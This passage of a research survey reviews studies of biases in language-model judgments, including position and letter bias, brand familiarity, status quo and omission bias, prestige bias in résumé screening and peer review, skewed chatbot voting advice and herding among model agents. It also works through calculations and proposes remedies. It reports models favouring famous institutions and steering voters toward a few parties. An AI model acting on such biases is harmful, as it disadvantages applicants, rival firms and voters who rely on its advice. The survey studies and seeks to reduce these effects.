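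An opposing force favors recent text. Many models keep track of the distance between tokens in a way that weakens attention to distant ones. For one simple version of this mechanism, Wu and colleagues calculate roughly how far back the most influential token lies:

distance in tokens = number of layers ÷ (e^m − 1)

Here m is the rate at which attention fades with each token of distance. If m is 0.2, a value made up for illustration, the most influential token is about 145 tokens from the end of the prompt in a model with 32 layers and 289 tokens from the end in a model with 64. If the prompt ends with two bids of 250 tokens each, that token would be in the second bid for the 32-layer model and in the first bid for the 64-layer model. Models built on the same principle could therefore be biased in opposite directions.

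Training data also affects these preferences. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the one item among eight that matched a query and give its label. Even when the right item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored early items, and networks with more layers favored them more strongly. When the right item always came first or last during training, networks that tracked position learned to favor both ends and did worst when the right item was in the middle.

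This account fits the preference for early candidates in long lists better than the preference of some model judges for the second summary. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over a list of 80 candidates and that Phi-4-mini attended more to the later ones, yet both mostly picked early candidates. These models therefore don't simply choose the candidates they attend to most. This doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because in their account much of the first option's influence is indirect, through the tokens in between.

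Sometimes the software around a model preserves the original order. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes systems that ask a model to sort a list of search results. If the model leaves some results out, a common fix is to add them at the end in their original order. A city that used this method to re-sort last year's long ranking of suppliers could keep part of the old order even if the model had no preference for it.

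### The letter or the place?

A model that often answers "A" may favor the first position or the letter itself. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 20 now-outdated models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored C, choosing it 32.3% of the time.

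To separate the two explanations, the researchers first shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. A preference for a position in the list would then spread across all the letters and largely cancel out. They also removed the letters and had the model answer with an option's text, which leaves only a preference for position. They measured bias by how much a model's success rate varied with the letter or position of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on a broad knowledge test, this variation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias evidently came from the letters.

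The results were less clear for other models. Llama-30B still strongly preferred certain positions after the letters were removed. For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three tests, possibly because a preference for certain letters had partly offset a preference for certain positions.

Models of different sizes that learned from the same data did not share a consistent preference for particular answer letters. Zheng and colleagues therefore suspect that the preference comes from a complicated interaction between the data, its order and the size of the model, rather than simply from one letter being the right answer more often in the training text.

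Newer models also favor certain letters. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) presented models with four completely empty options, and most of them systematically preferred C. With nothing to compare, even a tiny preference for a letter can decide every answer, so this result doesn't show that a letter could outweigh a better bid. But it does mean that an official who labels the bids "A" and "B" adds a second irrelevant feature besides their order.

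### Frequency or reputation?

Brands that appear often in training text tend to be ones that people buy, review and praise. The experiments that put different names on the same product show that models use something they learned about the name, but can't show whether it was how often the name was mentioned or what was said about it.

An experimenter could separate the two by training a small model on text about invented caterers:

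| Caterer | Mentions in training | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10,000 | Neutral facts, such as addresses |
| Birch | 10,000 | Complaints |
| Cedar | 100 | Praise |
| Dogwood | 100 | Neutral facts |

The model would then compare identical bids under these names. If only frequency matters, Alder and Birch should do equally well and beat the other two. If only content matters, Cedar should come first and Birch last, with no difference between Alder and Dogwood. The experimenter could add caterers with high reported sales but no reviews, to test whether models treat popularity as a sign of quality. The experimenter would also need to train several copies of the model and swap the names between them, in case one name sounds better than the others.

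Existing evidence suggests that how often a name is mentioned only partly explains these preferences. In the Italian shopping experiment, known brands beat invented ones, but extra fame had no detectable effect. A model ranked the cable company Spectrum lower when shown its name. A model may need a minimum number of mentions to recognize a name, after which the content of those mentions could matter more than their number.

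Frequency affects the answer more directly when the user lists no options, because the model then has to produce a name token by token, and names that often followed similar text in training start out more probable. Post-training may strengthen this effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that attributes models' repetitive output to human raters' preference for familiar content. It also cites a study in which a post-trained model answered each question in a test called TruthfulQA several times, and for 40% to 79% of the questions its answers all had the same meaning. A model that has learned to give the typical answer would probably name the typical brand, but neither finding is about brands.

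A model can learn to write familiar things without also learning to prefer them when it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of post-training. The models' stories became more predictable. After post-training, Zephyr's stories were about 24% less surprising per token to a model from the other family. But when the same models judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, although the data don't rule out growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. If the same is true of brands, popularity bias could grow during post-training without any increase in familiarity bias.

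### Copying human choices

Models may favor the current supplier because they copy human choices, even when those choices contain no information about quality.

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested such copying in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the currencies had equal value but that people preferred one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery and a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, so it was always worth 10 units.

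When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants copied people's preference at no cost, taking the sure amount in the preferred currency but not in the other. When it was 5, copying meant giving up half the money, and 17.0% still did it. The models therefore traded off people's preference against the cost, much as the scoring rule trades off a label bonus against a difference in quality.

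Copying people's preference in the first experiment could be sensible, since they might have had an unstated reason for it, such as shops that accept only Tenits. The second experiment was meant to rule this out. In it, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The models still favored Tenits, with an effect size of 0.72, and GPT-4o treated the choice as a real preference in every written answer. The paper gives the first experiment's effect size as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another, so it's unclear which experiment had the larger effect.

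Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied behavior without understanding it. But the second prompt still told the models that people "tend to treat them differently", which strongly hints that a preference exists. A cleaner version would leave out that sentence and report only the choices.

They also tested loss aversion, a possible cause of status quo bias. The models read about a fictitious experiment in which people either avoided or accepted bets that could lose money, then decided whether to take the same bets. Qwen weighed losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about cautious people, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about bold people. Changing the experiment's size from 43 participants to 10,583 made no detectable difference to either model, although the larger sample should have carried more weight.

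In a final experiment, the models read real research on loss aversion. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times after one that reported almost none. Without an abstract, the figure was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have been following instructions. The models also read the research in the prompt, and research in their training text may not have the same effect.

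If this copying extends to suppliers, a model that is told most councils renew their contracts should be more likely to recommend renewal, even if it is also told that those councils never compared bids. The label "current supplier" might have a similar but weaker effect.

Imitation does not easily explain why models preferred change in the management tests, unless they were imitating business writing about managers. But if imitation can explain a preference in either direction, researchers can predict very little from it without first identifying the text the model is imitating.

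### What does post-training add?

More advanced models are not always less biased. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to four families of models. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between $500 more for certain and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In another, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer the same final outcomes, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second, so their choice depends on the starting point.

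On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku three times, and the larger Claude 3 Opus four times. The trend was the opposite on questions about beliefs, which test reasoning about evidence and probability, with fewer typical human answers and more correct ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

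Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings made the answers about preferences more human-like, but they did not test this. The newer models also differed in size and training text, and they may have memorized more of the published answers. The trend toward more human-like answers does not clearly extend to status quo bias or omission bias. Each company's newer model had a smaller label bonus in the highway budget experiment, and larger models had less omission bias in the deer and hospital dilemmas.

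Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested the effect of post-training more directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They started with two models trained only to predict text and trained each one separately on two sets of example instructions and answers, three times per set with different random settings. They then measured 32 biases, including status quo bias, in the resulting 12 models. Models that shared a starting model had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by starting model scored 0.104, by examples 0.028 and at random 0.014.

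These results favor the first stage of training as the main source, but even 0.104 indicates only a weak pattern. That figure is for all 32 biases together, so status quo bias could be an exception. The two original models had different architectures as well as different training text. Because the later training used example answers, not human ratings, the experiment provides little evidence about Bini and colleagues' conjecture.

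Post-training can increase or decrease position bias. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked language models which of two stories was more creative, changing the order shifted OLMo-2's probabilities by an average of 15 percentage points before post-training and 37 once it was fully trained. For Zephyr, the shift grew from 15 to 21 points. The word "creative" may partly explain these increases, since the trained models could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order when asked which was more creative, but could when asked which was better.

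One possible source of these preferences is the reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to score answers during post-training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds position bias in strong reward models and warns that they could pass it on to the models they train. *Writing-Zero* (2025), by contrast, reports that its judge favored the second of two texts after training on examples, but chose it close to 50% of the time after further training with rewards.

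Cheung and colleagues suspect that models favor inaction because of the training that turns them into chatbots, which may reward caution. The bias also seems to be stronger when the decision is close. Lee and colleagues found a mean omission bias rate of 0.30 on dilemmas where their simulated philosophers disagreed, compared with 0.12 on a sample of the others. They expected this because people become more reluctant to act when the risks are ambiguous. But a constant bonus for inaction could produce the same result, because it would change more choices when the options are close.

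### Can researchers find the bias inside a model?

If a model computes something like a status quo bonus, researchers might be able to find it in the model's internal numbers. *CogBias*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, looked for such signals in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each internal number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to sort prompts into two groups. If the probe succeeds on prompts that weren't used to set its weights, the internal numbers contain information about the difference between the groups.

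In the first attempt, the probes sorted more than 99% of prompts correctly, but only because they had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which one group of prompts included and the other did not. In the second attempt, every prompt contained advice. For biases of judgment, the advice in one version was that earlier examples often predict future performance, and in the other that they do not. The probes sorted 97.8% of these prompts correctly on average, and 99.8% for biases of judgment.

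Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence that models represent biases internally, but the two versions still differ in wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the advice recommends or discourages a mental shortcut, even if the model never acts on it. The study also combined status quo bias with three other judgment biases, including anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number. Probes trained on one model did no better than guessing on the other.

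Changing a model's internal numbers is a stronger test of cause than reading them. Subtracting the direction that separates the two groups reduced biased answers, but subtracting random directions worked almost as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate a mechanism specific to any one bias. A better probe for status quo bias would use pairs of prompts that differ only in which caterer is labeled "current", and it would need to predict which pairs change the model's recommendation.

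### Intended caution and unintended bias

Some caution is deliberate. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. In the January 2026 version, the company asked for a strong default toward conventional, expected behavior but also warned that too much caution has real downsides. In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI told models to limit unintended side effects when they act for a user.

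These rules cover the model's own actions. They are a good reason for an agent to ask before it cancels a contract, but not for a model to recommend the current caterer to an official who will make the decision. Still, a model that receives better ratings for careful conduct in training might also learn to give conservative advice, although none of the experiments above tested this.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many mental shortcuts serve people well in some circumstances, so developers have to decide which ones a model should keep instead of removing every human-like bias.

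If a model favors the incumbent out of deliberate caution, its preference should change with the risk. To test this, one prompt could offer the challenger a one-month trial that the city can end at no cost, and another a five-year contract with no exit. A cautious model would be more willing to recommend the trial. A third prompt could make the incumbent the riskier choice, for example by saying it has failed two hygiene inspections. A cautious model would then favor the challenger, while a model that gives extra weight to the word "current" would still favor the incumbent.

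## What follows for hiring, funding and other allocation decisions?

Small preferences matter most when the options are close or when many people consult the same model. In direct tests, the order of two résumés affected which candidate a model picked, and a model rated a paper slightly higher when it came from a famous university. Chatbots that gave voting advice favored a few parties, though party size alone doesn't explain which ones. The grant experiments measured how well models agree with experts, not which applicants they favor, so we have to calculate how a given bias would affect funding.

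### Hiring

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that employers and applicants are both using AI much more in recruitment. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. They therefore knew in advance which of two résumés should win.

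All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so these results don't quite support Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker candidate was more likely to win when the stronger one came first.

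The models also compared four résumés at a time, in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate had the best chance of being chosen when listed last, and a worse chance the closer it was to the top. An employer who lists internal candidates first would put them at a disadvantage with these models, although other models have favored early candidates in long lists.

Judging each résumé separately prevents their order from affecting the result, but it can create ties. MiniMax-M3 gave one software engineer's résumé an average of 72.0 points out of 100, and 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed. When the same model could answer only "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted both versions every time. The employer then needs another way to decide who gets the interview. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models don't reliably abstain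 when two candidates are equally qualified, so an employer can't count on the model to point out a tie.

Roy and colleagues did not vary the prestige of the candidates' former employers. A job at a famous company can be evidence of ability, since the company may have chosen carefully among many applicants. A good test would replace a famous employer's name with an obscure one while keeping the candidate's duties and results the same, first in a résumé with little detail and then in one with a lot. The employer's name should matter less in the detailed résumé.

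### Papers from famous universities

Scientific conferences have begun to build models into peer review. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gives two examples from machine learning. At ICLR 2025, a model gave reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 of their reviews, and ICML 2026 ran a randomized experiment on policies for reviewers' use of models.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested whether the author's university affects a model's rating. They had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each paper appeared under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, with the text unchanged. The table shows which version got the higher rating on a scale of 1 to 10, for four of the models and the accepted papers:

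| Model | Higher-ranked university | Lower-ranked university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

Most comparisons were ties, but when the ratings differed, all nine models favored the higher-ranked university more often. One review included the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

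Ties in whole-number ratings can conceal small differences. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated each model's expected rating from the probability it gave to each possible rating. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favored the higher-ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. The researchers call this preference a hidden bias. The percentages show how often the model favored each university, not by how much, because even a lead of a hundredth of a point counts.

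University rank had a modest effect on decisions. QwQ 32B accepted 21.4% of the originally rejected papers when they came from a highly ranked university and 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. It rejected 3.2% and 7.9% of the originally accepted papers, respectively. The university therefore changed the outcome for about 4 or 5 papers in 100, and most of QwQ's disagreements with the original decisions had some other cause.

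Personal status also affected the ratings. Each model, in at least 20% of comparisons, rated an author with 100 publications in leading venues higher than one with none, and the reverse was rare. A long record could be weak evidence that the authors ran their experiments carefully, which a reader can't fully check from the paper. But it gives no information about whether the paper is clear or original.

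In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in other sciences. They gave GPT-4o mini ten published papers under 40 invented names and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and a less prestigious public university near each. The less prestigious universities lowered the model's quality scores by 1.0% when it acted as an editor and by 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it also recommended rejecting papers from these universities 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, though the evidence for this difference is weak. All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. A penalty of the same size could change more decisions among ordinary submissions.

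Howell and colleagues found that the authors' gender and race had smaller effects than institutional prestige. They suggest that post-training has corrected some demographic biases but not the bias toward prestigious institutions. Employers and funders who test a model only for racial and gender discrimination could therefore miss a preference for famous institutions.

Models don't always favor people with higher status. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested five models in the role of a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a résumé with only one person. Most models chose a PhD candidate over a tenured professor. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favored people from poorer countries, whereas two small models favored people from the Global North. These decisions were about access, where need is a sensible criterion, so they don't contradict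 the results on papers. In a pilot study with one request at a time, all five models approved every request, so their preferences became visible only when the resource was scarce.

### Do model reviewers undervalue new ideas?

A large experiment suggests that a language model choosing among papers may favor familiar work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o mini compare conference papers in pairs and combined the results into a ranking. Its top-ranked papers had abstracts closer to their nearest matches among the other submissions than the human reviewers' top-ranked papers did. Similarity between abstracts is only a rough measure of novelty, because a paper on an unusual topic can contain an ordinary idea. The model also accepted only 12% of the papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50%, and its difficulty with mathematics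 may explain part of the result.

Other AI reviewers can be either more or less likely than human reviewers to call work novel. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, human reviewers described the work as novel in 62% of their statements about novelty, compared with 83% for a system called SEA and 41% for one called DeepReview.

GPT-4o mini's ranking also favored established institutions. Ten institutions produced 37.2% of its top papers at ICLR 2024, compared with 26.7% of the human reviewers' top papers. The prompt didn't include the authors' names or affiliations. The model may have preferred topics or writing styles that are common at those institutions, or it may have recognized some of the papers. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o mini still identified who wrote six of them, until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

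### Grants

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) describes how the Spanish foundation la Caixa uses a model to screen proposals. The model picks out the weakest proposals, and two experts look at each one quickly. If both agree that it is weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. This has slightly reduced the number of reviews. The two experts also limit the harm from a biased model, because either of them can prevent the early rejection of a new applicant whom the model underrates. A weak proposal from an established applicant might get a full review it doesn't deserve, which wastes time but doesn't decide who gets the grant.

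Models also help assess companies' applications to government and citizens' requests for financial support, according to work that Thelwall, Pride and colleagues cite in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). They had six open models score 2,267 recent proposals to two British research councils. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with varied prompts. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 would mean no relationship.

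The models saw only two sections of each proposal, and the study didn't test the effect of an applicant's reputation. But it did find that Gemma's scores varied much less than the reviewers' scores. On a scale of 1 to 6, the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, was about 0.3 for Gemma and more than 0.8 for the reviewers. A bonus of only 0.06 points for established applicants would therefore equal 0.2 standard deviations of Gemma's scores. Averaging more scores per proposal would make such a bonus larger relative to the remaining variation, because averaging reduces random variation but not the bonus.

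Suppose 40 established and 60 new applicants compete for 20 grants. Their proposals are equally good on average, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The model adds 0.2 standard deviations to every established applicant's score, and the funder takes the top 20. Measured in standard deviations above the new applicants' average, the cutoff c satisfies:

40 × P(Z > c − 0.2) + 60 × P(Z > c) = 20

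Here P(Z > c) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve exceeds c. Solving for c gives about 0.93. The bonus raises established applicants' chance of a grant from 20% to 23% and lowers new applicants' chance from 20% to 18%. This shifts about 1.4 of the 20 grants from new to established applicants.

The same bonus matters more in tougher competitions. With five grants, the success rate would be 6.3% for established applicants and 4.2% for new ones, instead of 5% for both. A new applicant's chance would then be a third lower than an established one's, compared with a quarter lower when there are 20 grants.

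### A bias that acts only in ties

Another model might use reputation only to break ties between proposals with the same score. This bias has no effect if all 100 scores differ, and an audit that uses only clearly unequal proposals would never detect it. It can still be more damaging than the bonus of 0.2 standard deviations.

Suppose ten proposals get a 6, thirty get a 5 and the rest get less. Both kinds of applicant are spread evenly over the scores, so the thirty proposals with a 5 include 12 from established applicants and 18 from new ones. The ten with a 6 all get grants, and ten grants remain for the thirty that tied:

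| How the model treats established applicants | Grants to 40 established applicants | Grants to 60 new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| Bonus of 0.2 standard deviations | 9.4 (23%) | 10.6 (18%) |
| Preference in ties, all scores different | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| Preference in ties, thirty proposals tied for ten grants | 14 (35%) | 6 (10%) |

Ties are common. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate papers from 1 to 10, most got a 6 or a 7. In the experiment with 16 universities, well over half of the ratings were the same whichever university was on the paper. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that funders might use models to break ties, because the models' scores agree with experts' scores more than they would by chance. That is a fair argument about accuracy, but a small preference for famous applicants has the most influence when the model breaks ties.

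### Voting advice

In October 2025, a week before a Dutch parliamentary election, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned people not to ask chatbots how to vote. It had compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The far-right PVV came first 30% of the time and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

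Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) reports that the parliament had 15 parties and that the two favorites were polling at 20% and 16%. The advice should be judged against the views in each test, not against the polls. If the tests had represented all 15 parties equally, a perfect guide would have put one of those two first 13% of the time. The clearest errors involved parties such as the Christian Democratic CDA, which the chatbots almost never recommended even when the user's views matched its program exactly.

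Party size only partly explains which parties the chatbots favored. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won the most seats in the previous election, with 37 and 25. But the VVD had won 24 and had led the government for most of the previous 15 years, and the chatbots ranked it first much less often. They seem to have recommended one party to right-wing users and another to left-wing users, which would fit a tendency to name the most prominent party on each side. A preference for parties with experience in government would have helped the VVD and the CDA.

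A German study is more favorable to models. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) told Gemini 3 Flash how 6,022 people who had voted in 2025 viewed taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. They then used experts' ratings of the parties to calculate which party was closest to each voter. Gemini recommended that party for just under 70% of the voters. For a slim majority, it picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for.

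Gemini still recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the calculation did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. The BSW was only a year old at the election, so the model's training data may have contained little about it. But Die Linke is older than the AfD, so newness can't explain why Gemini hardly ever recommended it. Neither country's results fit a simple preference for established parties, but both show that a model can give most users reasonable advice while almost never recommending a particular party.

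### Investments and software

The experiments above provide less evidence about investments and software. On the classic investment question, GPT-4.1 showed almost no preference for the current holding, but the question didn't vary the size or fame of the companies. A list of investments with many large companies wouldn't be evidence of bias, since large companies make up most of the stock market's value. A better test would give a model the accounts of two companies and swap their names.

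The experiment in which models chose between software tools with different descriptions didn't vary how established the tools were. A programmer may have good reason to choose an older code library, because it has more users, better documentation and more examples in the model's training text, which should help the model write correct code. A tester could put the full documentation of both libraries in the prompt and measure how many errors the model makes with each. If the model makes no more errors with the newer library but still recommends the older one, the older library's additional training examples don't justify the preference.

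### One model and a whole market

Suppose a million small businesses ask a model to choose between two accounting programs that are equally good and cost the same. The model very slightly prefers the better-known one, with a name bonus of 0.1 on the scale used for the two caterers. The better-known program gets 52.5% of the customers at a temperature of 1 and all of them at a temperature of 0.

The businesses choosing a program have lost nothing, since the two programs are equally good, but the rival has lost its entire market because everyone used the same tie-break. A million human advisers would also have arbitrary preferences, but these would differ, so both companies would survive. Real businesses have different needs and write different prompts, so the rival would usually keep some customers.

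Users can start to lose later if the rival closes, because the remaining company then has less reason to keep its price down. Even if the rival survives, it may need a discount to overcome the model's preference. In the experiment on brands, an unknown skincare brand needed a discount of about 7%. With a threshold that size, the better-known company could charge several percent more than an equally good rival and still keep the model's recommendation.

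*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a simulation in which applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than applicants who wrote their own. If many employers use one model, applicants have a reason to use it too, so a developer that already has many customers gains more. The simulation compared these résumés with ones written by people, so it doesn't show how much an applicant would lose by using a rival's model.

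Shared models can also make repeated rejection more likely. An applicant with a 20% chance at each of three funders has a 49% chance of at least one grant if the funders judge independently. If all three rank the same applicants with the same model and get the same scores, the chance stays at 20%, because the same people win each time.

### When models follow other models

An option can also become the incumbent by luck, as Hashemi and colleagues showed in an October 2026 experiment in which model agents recommended new songs. Each model played the agents in 17 separate groups. One group had 1,440 agents that never saw how popular the songs were, and the other 16 had 720 agents each that saw the running counts of recommendations.

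The same song could do well in one group and badly in another. If the counts had no effect, its share of recommendations would have been similar in every group. When songs were listed by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the group without counts did, for all 13 models. When songs were listed in random order, this was true for 12 of the 13.

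Position bias was probably not the main cause. When the agents couldn't see any counts, most models chose songs about equally often from all parts of the list. Only GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B chose songs near the top somewhat more often.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the models with people in the 2006 Music Lab experiment, where participants listened to unknown songs and could download them. By their main measure, seeing popularity counts shifted the models' choices away from their independent choices about nine times as much as it shifted people's when the songs were in random order, and four times as much when they were in order of popularity. People also corrected early mistakes. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. With the models, the match improved in some groups and worsened in others.

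The comparison with humans is rough because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music and recommended songs instead of downloading them. The effect was weaker in more capable models, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when popularity determined the order. Letting agents examine 12 songs instead of four also weakened the effect.

If cities used AI agents to choose caterers, and those agents could see what other cities' agents had chosen, a firm that won the first few contracts by chance could keep winning. Officials might take its many contracts as strong evidence of quality, though most of the agents had only followed earlier choices.

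### From recommendations to training data

A model's preference could in principle reinforce itself over several generations of models. The model recommends a well-known product, more people buy it and write about it, and the next model learns from that text. The experiments above support some of these steps better than others:

| Step | Observed? |
|---|---|
| Models rank known names above unknown ones | Yes, when only the name changes |
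| People act on a model's recommendation | Yes, in résumé screening, but the size of the effect elsewhere is unclear |
| Visible popularity attracts more choices | Yes, among people and among model agents choosing songs |
| Popular products take up more of the next model's training text | Plausible, but not tested in these experiments |
| The next model favors those products more strongly | Not tested in these experiments |

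The correlation between Google searches and models' brand recommendations doesn't show that the recommendations lead to more searches, since people made most of those searches without help from a model. The feedback loop between fame and recommendations would also weaken if fame beyond a certain point adds little, as the Italian shopping experiment suggests. In that case, the loop would mainly keep unknown products unknown, without making the most famous ones more dominant.

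### Compared with human panels

People who award grants and review papers have biases too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a leading economics journal, which accepted fewer papers from top-ranked institutions when reviewers couldn't see who the authors were. Sandström and Thelwall used 1994 applications for Swedish medical fellowships, which are famous because an earlier analysis found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get similar scores. Howell and colleagues didn't have people review the same ten papers, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4o mini's preference for prestige is stronger or weaker than a human reviewer's.

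The order of options affects people too. In the Music Lab, participants favored songs near the top of the list much more strongly than most models did. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people couldn't keep track of all 48 songs. A grant panel studies its proposals far more closely than that, so we can't infer much from this result about how much the order of a panel's agenda matters.

Human reviewers also disagree a lot. In the British study, the average correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal was 0.24, and between Gemma and a single reviewer it was 0.19. Members of the final panels agreed more, with a correlation of 0.38, but they had all seen the reviewers' scores first. Gemma's correlation with individual panel members was 0.14.

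Zhang and colleagues report similar agreement for papers. GPT-4o mini accepted 41.0% of the papers that human reviewers had accepted at ICLR 2024. In an experiment at another conference in 2021, a second human committee accepted 48.0% of the first committee's choices. A random selection of the same size as the model's would have included 31% of the accepted papers, so the model did only 10 percentage points better than chance. However, the papers it accepted later received an average of 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for those that people accepted and 8.6 for a random selection. Citations partly reflect how well known the authors are, so a ranking that favored established institutions would do well on this measure even if it overlooked better work.

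### How far do people follow a model's ranking?

A biased ranking does more harm when it influences people's decisions, and it often does. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which a model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of people screening résumés. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted reviews raise the scores and acceptance chances of borderline papers. They also report that 27% of reviewers at ICLR 2025 updated their reviews after feedback from a model. That feedback was about the reviews, so the figure doesn't show how many people would change their minds about a paper.

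A University of Amsterdam survey (2025) found that 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older. People who ask may not follow the advice.

Overruling a recommendation doesn't always improve the decision. Roy and colleagues mention research on employers that screened applicants with a test, which found that managers who made exceptions to the test's recommendations tended to hire people who left sooner. An official who always overrules the model when it favors the current caterer would sometimes reject the better bid.

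In the funding example, the bonus of 0.2 standard deviations moved about 1.4 grants. If the panel used the model's ranking for half of the grants and awarded the other half without bias, about 0.7 grants would move. But the bias hardly matters in clear cases and matters most in ties, so the panel would reduce its effect very little by deciding the clear cases itself and following the model only when proposals tied.

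## How can the effects be reduced, and at what cost?

Each remedy reduces only some of these tendencies. Asking the same question with the options in both orders corrects for position, hiding names reduces familiarity bias, and swapping the label or the default shows whether either one affected the recommendation. These changes to the prompt are more dependable than telling the model to be unbiased, which helped in some tests and backfired in others. However, they require extra calls to the model, remove information and leave more decisions open.

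### Asking in both orders

An official comparing two bids can ask the model which is better, then ask again in a new conversation with the bids reversed. This takes two calls instead of one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a rule for combining the answers, which keeps the preference if both orders agree and otherwise chooses at random. A city wouldn't want to award a contract at random, so it should treat disagreement as a tie and let people decide.

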